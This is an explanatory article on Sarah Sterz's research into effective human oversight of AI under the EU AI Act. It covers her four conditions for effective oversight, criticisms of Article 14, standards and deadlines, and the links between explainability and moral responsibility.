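# Sarah Sterz on effective human oversight, explainability and responsibility for AI

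## Sarah Sterz and the legal duty to oversee AI

Sarah Sterz is a computer scientist and philosopher at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. She works on human oversight of AI, which means that at least one person supervises a system, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. AI systems already help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and help doctors find tumours. A European law, the AI Act, will require people to oversee the riskier of these systems "effectively". The Act does not specify what makes oversight effective, and Sterz and her co-authors have tried to do so.

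### Training and collaborators

Sterz earned a bachelor's in computer science in 2017 and a master's in philosophy in 2019, both at Saarland University, and studied for a time in Luxembourg and at St Andrews in Scotland. In July 2019 she joined the chair of Holger Hermanns, a professor of computer science. Her undated Saarland University page, which lists publications up to 2025, describes her as his doctoral student. She is the main lecturer of "Ethics for Nerds", a course that teaches computer scientists the philosophy and ethics relevant to their work. Because she knows both computer science and philosophy, she also sits on the ethics review board of the faculty of mathematics and computer science and on the university's commission on the ethics of security-relevant research.

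Sterz co-wrote all but one of the eleven publications listed on her page. The exception is a 2024 conference paper on human intervention in AI. Her central paper on oversight, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), has seven authors. Sterz, Hermanns and Sebastian Biewer wrote it as computer scientists at Saarland. Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), is a computer scientist and philosopher like Sterz. Markus Langer is a psychologist, at Freiburg when the paper came out, and Anne Lauber-Rönsberg and Philip Meinel are legal scholars at TU Dresden. The paper draws on philosophy for its account of moral responsibility, on psychology for its material on exhaustion, motivation and misplaced trust in machines, on computer science for its stop buttons and explanation tools, and on law for its reading of the AI Act. The European AI Office,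 which helps to enforce the Act, invited the group to explain the paper at a conference in Sweden in September 2024, as Saarland Informatics Campus reported in *Experts formulate “AI ground rules” for human supervision* (2024).

Sterz's link to CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, is looser than Baum's. CERTAIN is a research consortium that legally belongs to DFKI. In his curriculum vitae, Baum (2024) lists himself as head of the centre from December 2023, and an undated CERTAIN notice places him on its executive board. Sterz's own page mentions no post there. She works with Baum, and the European Regional Development Fund and the state of Saarland partly funded the 2024 oversight paper through a scheme called "(To)CERTAIN".

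### Who has to comply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its duties start later. It has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes. Sterz and four colleagues, including Hermanns and Lauber-Rönsberg, wrote a guide to it for software developers, *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025.

A developer first needs to know their legal role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a company that buys a hiring tool, uses a system under its own authority. Most programmers work for providers. A firm can also become a provider by modifying an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk.

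Hermanns and colleagues then lead the programmer through a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the program is AI at all. The Act covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs, and the guide bases its reading on the word "how". On this reading, a system that has learned from data how to decide asylum claims is AI, but one that applies rules written by people is not, however complicated the rules. A compiler, which translates source code for a computer, is not AI either. So the duty of oversight can depend on how engineers built a system, even where the risk to the asylum seeker is the same. Some legal scholars want a broader definition. Hermanns and colleagues expect disputes about the boundary, but they think few programmers will have a borderline case in practice, since most of the systems in question learn from data.

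Further questions separate prohibited systems (certain kinds of social scoring, for example) from high-risk systems and from the rest. A high-risk AI system is one that the Act puts under special duties because it may harm health, safety or fundamental rights. It can get that label in two ways:

- **Annex III** lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment, education, credit, policing, asylum and the courts.
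- **Annex I** lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product-safety law in question requires a third party to assess it.

A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and does not profile people. Hermanns and colleagues suspect that this exception could become an important way to avoid the strict duties, and they expect that the courts will have to decide how broad it is.

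Providers of high-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, logging, information for the deployer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance. It must then keep monitoring the system after the sale, and repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. The guide also warns that providers may have an indirect duty to make explanation possible. Under Article 86, deployers of Annex III systems must explain to the people affected what part the system played in a decision, and they can hardly do so if the provider has built a system that nobody can explain.

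### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Six other requirements also aim at a safe system, but researchers at a 2025 seminar, which Schloss Dagstuhl summarised in *Oversight of AI, can it work?*, described oversight as a safety net for the risks that technical means cannot remove. They also concluded that systems with considerable remaining risks will come onto the European market. Much of the protection then depends on the skill, motivation and working conditions of the person overseeing the system.

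Sterz and colleagues name that person the "oversight person". They dropped "human overseer" after a reviewer pointed out the word's connotations in the United States. The provider has to identify appropriate measures that let the deployer carry out effective oversight, and paragraph 4 of Article 14 sets out five things that the oversight person must be able to do. In the text that Sterz and colleagues analysed, a corrected version from shortly before the Act's final adoption, these are:

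- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
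- (e) to intervene in the system's operation, or to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", so a provider need not implement every one of them in every system.

Article 26(2) puts a matching duty on the deployer, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two duties depend on each other, because a deployer cannot easily add a stop button to a robot that came without one, and the provider has no way to make sure that the worker beside the robot knows when to press it or that the foreman will tolerate its use.

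### When the duties apply

Neither duty applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, with a later date for Annex I products. The European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union published the resulting law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Under this law, the chapter sections that contain Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The delay, according to its recitals, was due to the late arrival of technical standards and of national supervisory structures.

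The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. A system counts as already on the market if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before then. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, keep its design unchanged, and go on selling it to private employers without ever having to comply with Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

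The Omnibus also moves some of the duties into other laws. One of Sterz and colleagues' standard examples is a factory robot with a stop button. Such machinery now falls outside most of the AI Act, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

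### Objections to the drafting

Sterz and colleagues support the aim of Article 14 but criticise its fourth paragraph as "a loose collection of items" that seemed useful during the legislative process. The stop button in (e) is hardware that an engineer can install and an inspector can press, whereas the understanding of "capacities and limitations" in (a) could mean anything from reading a leaflet to a month of training. They add that the Act should have separated more clearly what providers, deployers and oversight persons each have to do. According to the guide for programmers, many of the Act's requirements are broad on purpose, so that they fit many kinds of system and leave the detail to standards. This partly defends the legislators because it explains why (a) is vague, but it does not explain why (a) and (e) are in the same list.

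The authors also object that automation bias looks out of place among the more technical and operational items on the list. People who supervise machines are also subject to hindsight bias, overconfidence, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They get tired and lose motivation. Automation bias may deserve special mention, since the paper treats it as especially likely where a system is usually right, and firms will want to buy such systems. But knowing about automation bias doesn't make an overseer less exhausted, and nothing in the list deals with exhaustion.

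Paragraph 4 also requires an understanding of the system's output but does not mention its input. Suppose that a hiring tool receives an applicant's two years of parental leave as two years of unemployment and gives the applicant 40 points out of 100. The oversight person may know exactly what 40 points mean and still miss the fault if they do not know about the error in the input. A court could perhaps interpret ability (a) to include knowledge of inputs, so the gap may be smaller in law than in the wording. But a developer who uses the list as a checklist would still overlook the input. Sterz and colleagues offer this case as evidence for their own approach, which starts from four conditions that the oversight person must meet (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions) and derives the details from them.

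The most consequential objection concerns the technical standards that the EU relies on to fill in the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law, but in a dispute a court would still have to examine whether the measures make oversight effective in the sense of Article 14(1). The standard-setters have no definition of effectiveness to work from, and Sterz and colleagues therefore see a risk that the standards will fail in court. No court can have tested this yet, because the duties do not yet apply.

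### The standards in 2026

Work on the standards was at an early stage when the paper came out, and it later fell behind schedule. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, agreed on exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the Act.

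A separate standard for human oversight is now a public draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to the entry for its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). That leaves less than three months to publish a final version in 2026.

DIN's table of contents for the draft allows some comparison with the criticisms of 2024. The draft has separate clauses on how to disregard, override and reverse an output and on how to reach a safe state, so abilities (d) and (e) get the detail that Article 14 lacks. It groups oversight measures by whether the person steps in during continuous monitoring, in response to an alert, or in a review afterwards. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload, and cases where no human could intervene in real time. The draft goes further than the Act on automation bias, with a clause on testing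 for it as well as one on awareness. But the heading "Automation bias and human factors" contains only these two clauses, which is close to the imbalance that Sterz and colleagues objected to. Several headings concern outputs, but none concerns inputs or mentions the oversight person's motivation.

Some of this may follow from the draft's audience. DIN describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These are largely providers, but deployers decide how long shifts last and whether employees get into trouble for overruling the machine. Guidance for deployers may have to come from the Commission, whose guidelines under the amended Act are to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14.

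## Four conditions for effective human oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight without defining "effective", so Sterz and colleagues build a definition from the purpose of oversight. In line with the Act, they take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can usually do this reliably only if some available action would avert the risk (causal power), they are able to carry it out (self-control), they know about both the risk and the action (epistemic access), and they want to avert the risk (fitting intentions). On their definition, an oversight person is effective if and only if they meet all four conditions.

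Oversight can have other purposes, such as better accuracy, more trust or clearer accountability. Sterz and colleagues present their definition as one of several possible definitions and see no obvious conflict between it and these other aims.

### Definitions and test cases

Causal power is the power "to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world, which in oversight means the system or its effects. How much power a person needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to overrule a ranking and report the problem to the provider. Someone who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does someone whose stop button is broken or whose objections the organisation ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call such cases "pseudo-options" and distinguish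 them from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for fun.

Sterz and her co-authors do not discuss a worker who would be fired for pressing a working stop button. By their distinction, this worker has causal power, because pressing the button would stop the line. If fear keeps the worker from pressing it, the failure has to count under another condition, probably intentions, even though the employer caused it.

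Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. The overseer needs to understand what the system is doing, what risks and benefits it brings, how they could intervene, and what would happen if they did. Some risks also call for social or cultural knowledge. The overseer may be unsure or ignorant about many things, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

A person has self-control if they can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. The paper's example of failure is a supervisor of autonomous vehicles whose job is so dull that a normal person could not help daydreaming. Even if the supervisor has a working override and knows how to use it, the oversight is ineffective. Sterz told Saarland Informatics Campus that, similarly, someone who has sifted through 200 applications in a day might make mistakes with the 201st.

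A harder case is an overseer who sees a robot about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. Sterz and colleagues hold that this person makes a split-second decision, and so count the overseer as self-controlled and effective. They concede that one could call the movement a mere jolt, in which case the overseer would fail the condition even though the colleague is unharmed. They suggest changing "can decide" to "could decide" to avoid this result, but keep the simpler wording because "could" would need a discussion of its own.

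Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. An overseer should intend to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests, including those of the system's users. A racist who oversees an admissions tool and overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have power, knowledge and self-control, but will use them to do harm. Sterz and colleagues call this oversight ineffective "in the relevant respects"; the same person might still reliably correct a wrongly entered exam grade. An unmotivated employee who won't make the effort also fails this condition, and is a more common problem than an overseer with bad will.

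### Why competence is not a fifth condition

Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition. A competent person, roughly, knows what to do and is able to do it, and the definition already covers both. Competence makes an overseer more likely to gain the necessary knowledge, keep their self-control and use their power well. Sterz and colleagues doubt that an incompetent person could be effective at all.

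The choice also makes sense for a reason not given in the paper. Competence usually describes what someone can do in general, whereas whether they meet the conditions can change from one hour to the next. A radiologist at the end of a double shift is still competent, but may be too tired to oversee an AI system effectively.

### What helps and hinders overseers

To make the conditions usable, Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one usually affects. Five concern the system's design, six the individual overseer and five the working environment. Training can support all four conditions. Time pressure weakens epistemic access, because an overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning cannot find out what caused it. If the overseer has only a split second to override the system, time pressure also removes causal power. Office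 work has the same problem. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, described overseers of decisions to ban Gmail accounts as having a tight schedule and many cases to review, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Role conflict undermines an overseer's intentions. Suppose a human resources manager must invite only the best candidates and also check the hiring tool for unfairness. These duties conflict if the manager can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

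Accountability may make overseers pay closer attention, because they expect to have to justify their conduct. But if they must write a report only when they override the system, they may accept outputs they would otherwise have overruled.

Sterz and her colleagues offer these links as examples and say that some need considerable empirical research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Langer but not Sterz, provides a little. In the study, twelve people with grading experience, in four groups, oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Most started to mark every test themselves and compare their marks with the AI's, which they later judged inefficient. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant knew that the task was oversight but said that the layout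 of the answers brought back old marking habits.

When the groups designed their own interfaces on paper, two of them left out the button for accepting or rejecting each single test, and one separated finding errors from correcting them. Others sorted the answers so that borderline cases stood out. Faas and colleagues connect such features to the four conditions because stimulating work helps people stay attentive and motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely. The workshops show how easily a capable overseer can end up doing the wrong job. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether the new interfaces help people catch more errors.

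### What Article 14(4) leaves out

Sterz and colleagues compare their conditions with the five abilities in Article 14(4). The abilities to disregard an output (d) and to stop the system (e) correspond to causal power and self-control. Understanding the system (a) and interpreting its output (c) belong to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias (b) belongs to epistemic access, and also to self-control because trusting a system for a long time can make an overseer careless.

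The list barely covers fitting intentions. Sterz and her co-authors explain that the law regulates actions, not what people privately want. They find two partial substitutes. Item (b), on automation bias, addresses intentions indirectly, because that bias can turn into an unwillingness to do the job. The Act's penalties also give people a reason to comply.

The gap is understandable in a provision addressed to providers, but it could matter in court. If judges interpreted "effective" in Article 14(1) as meeting the four conditions, a provider could enable all five abilities and the oversight could still be ineffective because the deployer's employee was bored or hostile.

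### Testing "if and only if"

Sterz and colleagues do not discuss whether the threat of sanctions could make an ill-disposed overseer effective. Suppose the racist admissions overseer knows that a colleague reviews every override and that one more biased decision will get them fired. Out of fear, they now correct the tool's errors fairly. The definition requires "fitting" intentions, meaning intentions that suit the role, and does not mention motives. A person can intend to reduce risks for a selfish reason, so on this reading the frightened overseer meets the condition and is not a counterexample to the definition. The reading is better than one that requires sincere concern for the applicants, because the overseer would then be effective without meeting the condition, and the definition would be false.

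Sanctions would still be a weak substitute for good will, because the colleague can review overrides but would find it much harder to notice an unfair rejection that the overseer saw and chose not to override.

The conditions are harder to apply when two people divide the task. Suppose an analyst understands a system's faults but has no access to the controls, while an operator has the controls and acts on the analyst's warnings without understanding them. Together they may reduce risk very well, but neither has both the knowledge and the power that the definition requires of an oversight person. One could reply that the operator knows enough by knowing that the analyst is reliable. If that is not enough, the conditions have to apply to the pair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), a later framework by twenty authors including Baum but not Sterz, treats oversight as something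 that organisations often distribute over several people and levels. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct individual reports while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance.

An overseer who meets all four conditions can still miss errors. For example, a tumour-detection tool might miss a tumour that almost any expert would take for scar tissue, and the radiologist overseeing it might miss it too, even if she is rested, conscientious, well trained and able to overrule the tool. If epistemic access means knowing enough for the job in general, she meets every condition and the patient still comes to harm. If it means knowing about this particular risk, she lacks epistemic access and the definition holds, but nobody could have discovered her lack of access in time. An inspector has to judge oversight before the harm occurs and so can use only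 the general reading, under which the conditions make success more likely without guaranteeing it.

The argument for the definition supports only the claim that the four conditions are necessary, since it says that people can usually avert risks only if they meet them. Showing that the conditions are also sufficient would take a further argument. In their conclusion, Sterz and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "generally suitable" for a person who meets all four.

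### Green's objection

Green doubts that people can provide the oversight that policies require of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume, without examination, that people can perform the functions assigned to them, although the evidence suggests that they can't. Sterz and colleagues report that he also worries that oversight legitimises imperfect systems, and that he wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

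Sterz and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that people miss errors because they trust a system too much and overrule correct outputs because they trust it too little, and they see an irony in asking people to supervise a machine that is supposed to overcome human imperfections. But they also cite studies in which operators did spot a system's errors, and a promising method for dividing the work between people and machines. The machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used; if it has several, a person picks one. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from such a set.

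Their main reply is that nobody can sensibly reject or require effective oversight before saying what it is. This is a fair argument for having a definition, but it does not rebut Green's evidence. In their terms, Green found that overseers often lack epistemic access. If people cannot gain that access for a given system, the definition implies that effective oversight of that system is impossible.

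Newer evidence mostly favours Green. Human involvement tends to lower the accuracy of AI-based decisions, according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an undated article that cites work from 2026. Its funding note names Langer, Baum and Johann Laux of the University of Oxford. In the article's example, a medical tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctors overseeing it are right in 80%. If we assume that there are only two possible diagnoses and that tool and doctor err independently, they will disagree about 26 patients in every 100. The tool will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. A doctor who overrules the tool at every disagreement will correct 8 errors and introduce 18. To improve on the tool, the doctor must be able to tell in which disagreements it is wrong, and good intentions do not help with that.

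Accuracy is an imperfect measure of oversight, however, because it counts all errors equally. An overseer who wrongly changes ten harmless outputs but stops one lethal dose lowers accuracy and reduces risk. In-Mind also calls the AI Act "empirically naïve" for focusing almost entirely on risk and neglecting benefits such as transparency and the chance to contest a decision. The 2024 definition has the same focus.

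Gaube and colleagues add that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. An overseer who starts with epistemic access may therefore lose it over time, through no fault of their own.

### Later versions

Saarland University lists one paper that Sterz wrote alone on the subject, *Effective Human Intervention in AI and Beyond*, from the 2024 IEEE Smart World Congress. Its title refers to intervention in general, and the joint paper had already suggested that the four conditions would apply to many roles besides overseer.

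In the summer of 2025, Sterz and Langer presented the joint work at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a summary of their talk that lists only three conditions: "sufficient control and power", epistemic access and fitting intentions. Self-control seems to have merged with causal power. The shorter list is simpler, but it blurs a useful distinction between technical faults, such as a broken stop button, and lapses of attention, which may require redesigning the supervisor's job.

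A working group at the same seminar, which included Sterz, Langer and Baum, kept all four conditions but treated them as factors that "shape" effectiveness. In their view, oversight is effective only when it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and they treat the overseer's willingness to act as part of the ability to intervene. Judging by results avoids calling oversight effective when the radiologist meets every condition and still misses the tumour. But it requires waiting for results or simulating them, whereas a deployer can check the four conditions on the overseer's first day.

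The 2024 paper hardly addresses who counts as an overseer. Baum and Laux (2026) take up that question in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If a loan cannot go out until an employee approves it, the employee is a "gate" and forms part of the decision process. If the loan goes out by default and the employee can stop it, the employee is a "switch". Only a switch can be an overseer, and only if they are also prepared and able to reduce risks substantially. On this account, an employee who clicks "approve" on every loan without thinking is not an overseer, despite taking part in every decision.

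One person can hold both positions, like the human resources manager who selects candidates and checks the tool for unfairness. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. They suggest putting an independent overseer at a higher level, or building systems that reveal when the employee's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Their account also applies when a person is too slow to intervene. Nobody can correct an emergency braking decision in time, but someone can adjust in advance how sensitively the car brakes. Whether this counts as oversight depends on how well prepared that person is and how able they are to reduce the risk.

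### How much is enough

The definition relies heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues admit that it shares the vagueness they criticise in the AI Act. They defend this as intentional. A chatbot for students and an insulin pump require different knowledge and different power to intervene, so a fixed level would be wrong for most systems. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and calling an overseer effective means they are effective enough for their context. They say that how much is enough is an important question that goes far beyond their paper.

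The defence justifies the choice of conditions, which can help an inspector find faults that Article 14(4) does not cover, such as an unexplained input. But the inspector still has no threshold for deciding whether oversight is effective, so two inspectors who agree on all the facts could reach opposite verdicts.

Later work has not supplied a threshold. The legal working group at Dagstuhl concluded that any threshold requires a normative judgement, and Baum and Laux write that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Langer and colleagues report that another Dagstuhl group, which included Hermanns, proposed comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. A regulator could use such a comparison to learn how much risk an overseer removes, but would still have to decide how much risk may remain.

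## Explainability, moral responsibility and responsibility gaps

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility using three of their four conditions for effective oversight. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. An overseer who also has fitting intentions is effective, which Sterz and colleagues summarize as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

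If Sterz and her co-authors are right, a company that arranges effective oversight also has someone who can answer for the results. But that person has to know enough about the system, which is why explanations matter.

### The formula

The plus sign in the formula means "and". The formula follows from the two definitions, so it needs no separate evidence, but anyone who rejects either definition can reject the formula too. The racist who oversees an admissions tool is fully responsible for the harm despite being an ineffective overseer. A supervisor whose stop button is broken is neither effective nor responsible. An overseer is also responsible in this sense for reducing risks when nothing has gone wrong. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition of responsibility as a model for legal responsibility, which differs between areas of law and between legal systems.

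The definition is inspired by Merel Noorman's encyclopedia article on computing and moral responsibility. The idea of self-control comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call it "guidance control". Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if it results from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think this kind of control can be enough for responsibility even if the person could not have changed the outcome.

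Sterz and colleagues seem to require more for responsibility than Fischer and Ravizza do. Suppose a recruiter gladly approves a biased shortlist, unaware that the software would have sent it out even if she had clicked "reject". For Fischer and Ravizza, she can still be to blame for the shortlist. Under the 2024 definition, rejecting it was only a pseudo-option, so she seems to escape responsibility. This requirement suits a theory of oversight, because someone who cannot change the outcome cannot reduce the risk, but a theory of blame that includes it looks too lenient.

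Several people can be responsible for the same thing. If an overseer and a deployer each had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with a risk, both are responsible for it. For simplicity, Sterz and colleagues leave out group responsibility, though they say one could add it. Without it, an analyst who understands a fault and an operator who holds the controls may both escape responsibility for a harm they could have prevented together.

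### Why explanations matter

The argument from explainability to responsibility has three premises and a modest conclusion:

1. A person is morally responsible for the outcome of an AI-supported decision only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it.
2. An opaque system can deprive them of epistemic access.
3. A suitable explanation can restore that access.
4. So explainability can be a means to responsibility.

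An explanation is not enough by itself, since the person also needs causal power and self-control.

In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum, Sterz and colleagues (2023) support premise 2 with an invented example. Unica works for a university that uses software to score applicants for a doctoral programme, and her job is to catch unfair scores. To be responsible for the outcomes, she needs well-justified beliefs about the results of her decisions, at the very least that her decisions do not add to the unfairness in the world. If the software is a black box and she cannot see how it reaches its scores, nobody can expect her to have such beliefs. Biewer and colleagues conclude that it is then usually impossible to ascribe responsibility adequately.

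Their remedy is a monitor that warns Unica when the software would give a similar applicant a very different score. They claim only that it "alleviates" the problem by giving her better access to the system's fairness, so that she is no longer a mere button-pusher. The monitor also creates moral demands on other people, because someone has to decide which applicants count as similar and how far their scores may differ. These demands fall on developers and on the authorities and certifiers who can insist on suitable settings.

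The monitor uses only the system's inputs and outputs. If it gives Unica enough information, then she lacked only the knowledge of whether the scores were fair and did not need to know how the software calculated them. A good record in independent tests might give her some of the same knowledge. Premise 2 is therefore true of some opaque systems, but a system's opacity is not enough to make it true.

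Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Perspicuity Requirements*, use "perspicuity" for a family of properties that make a system easier to understand, including explainability, transparency, traceability and interpretability. They argue that software engineers should treat perspicuity as a class of requirements in its own right. A system can have some of these properties without explaining anything to its user. For example, a detailed log may let investigators find out afterwards what went wrong, even if it did not help the overseer at the time.

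### Responsibility gaps

Suppose a recruiter must approve every ranking that a hiring tool produces, and the tool gives no explanations. It ranks a Black woman last because of her race and sex, and the recruiter approves the ranking. The recruiter had the power to object and was in full control of herself. She knew that she was rejecting an applicant but had no way of knowing that she was discriminating. By the 2024 definition, she is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. If nobody else is responsible for the discrimination either, there is a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described such gaps in 2004, when he wrote about machines that learn to behave in ways their makers and operators can no longer predict.

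In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) examine almost the same case. Sterz is not an author of the paper, but they thank her for her input. They call the human resources manager Herbert and the applicant April, and ask who could be responsible for what happens to her.

If the hiring process is fully automated, the tool's developers are obvious candidates for responsibility. They did not decide about April, so they could be responsible only indirectly, through an earlier fault such as careless testing. But developers often cannot test for bias against a group because the data do not record who belongs to it, and a tool can treat some people unfairly even when its overall statistics look fine. The tool might even be the least biased one anyone could have built, in which case its developers did nothing wrong. When many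 firms have contributed to a system, it is also hard to say which firm is at fault, let alone which person. Baum and colleagues conclude that the best way to ensure responsibility is often to have a person see the output and make the final decision.

A company might welcome this conclusion because it could then blame Herbert for everything. Baum and colleagues reply that companies can share the blame if they could and should have done more. The 2024 definition also allows for this, since it lets several people be responsible at once.

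However, putting Herbert in charge does not close the gap if he knows no more than the recruiter. An explanation could help him. If it shows that April's race counted against her, he knows that he would be discriminating against her by rejecting her. If the tool instead relied on her university, hobbies and postcode, which together can reveal her race, the explanation might make him suspicious enough to check how similar candidates fared. Baum and colleagues do not claim that this always works, since the postcode may not make a manager suspicious if he does not know about indirect discrimination.

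Now suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the tool leaves her out. The tool may be biased, or it may have picked up that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for his view and cannot tell whether he or the tool is right. Whatever he does is then arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision. They add that the tool is pointless if Herbert can use its advice only when he already agrees with it. This goes a little too far, since even an unexplained disagreement can make him read an application again. They concede that he could sometimes go by past performance, if he or the tool has clearly done better, but it is often hard to tell whether a past hiring decision was the best one.

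Herbert makes the decision himself, so he is a "gate" rather than an overseer in the terms that Baum and Laux later proposed. Baum and colleagues expect their argument to apply, with changes, to many, but not all, people who only monitor decisions and can step in.

### Explanations that give reasons

Baum and colleagues want AI systems to give reasons, as a human adviser would. An explanation should state which considerations the system relied on, how much weight each had, and whether any cancelled or weakened another.

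In their example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The tool therefore ignores her degree and also counts the bribe as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, ignores the degree too, but he thinks someone from such a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learns only that the tool would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe just cancelled the value of the degree or also counted against her separately. If he knows the tool's reasons, he can weigh them against his own, and he is responsible for whatever he then decides, even if the decision is bad, because responsibility does not require good intentions.

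A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reason for its output, or something too complicated for people to grasp. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar inputs, and taking the reasons from that. A method called LIME already approximates systems this way and highlights the features that mattered most for an output. If LIME highlights the snow in a picture that the system has classified as a wolf, the user can see that something is wrong.

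But an approximation can also mislead. If the simpler model points to April's work experience when the original relied on her postcode, Herbert sees a plausible reason for her ranking that played no part in it. He will feel well informed but still not know that he is discriminating. Premise 3 therefore holds only for explanations that are accurate enough about the individual case.

### Whether gaps are a serious problem

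The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that they are. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he argues that people who worry about these gaps need to say more about when they occur and why they are bad.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons to avoid responsibility gaps. One is that people who have to expect blame will probably decide more carefully. The other is that April should be able to blame someone, since many people were involved in setting up and using the system that harmed her. They contrast her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, whom nobody wronged.

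The point about incentives is the weaker of the two, because the law can encourage care without establishing moral blame. Baum and colleagues themselves mention that the registered keeper of a car could be made liable for any damage it causes, regardless of fault. The comparison with Berta relies on an intuition that a sceptic need not share. If everyone involved took all reasonable care, it may be that April deserves compensation and a new decision but nobody deserves her anger. Baum and colleagues allow that some gaps are acceptable. Film recommendations matter too little to require a responsible person, and a self-driving car may be so much safer than a human driver that it should drive alone when there is no time to hand over control.

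Explanations would be useful even if Königs is right. If Herbert sees that April's race counted against her and puts her back on the list, he prevents the harm, so there is nothing to blame anyone for.

### The overseer who does not look

Suppose an overseer can open an explanation of each ranking with one click. She never does because she wants to go home early, and a discriminatory ranking goes through. By the 2024 definition, she is not responsible for the discrimination because she lacks epistemic access, so an overseer could avoid responsibility by not looking at the explanations.

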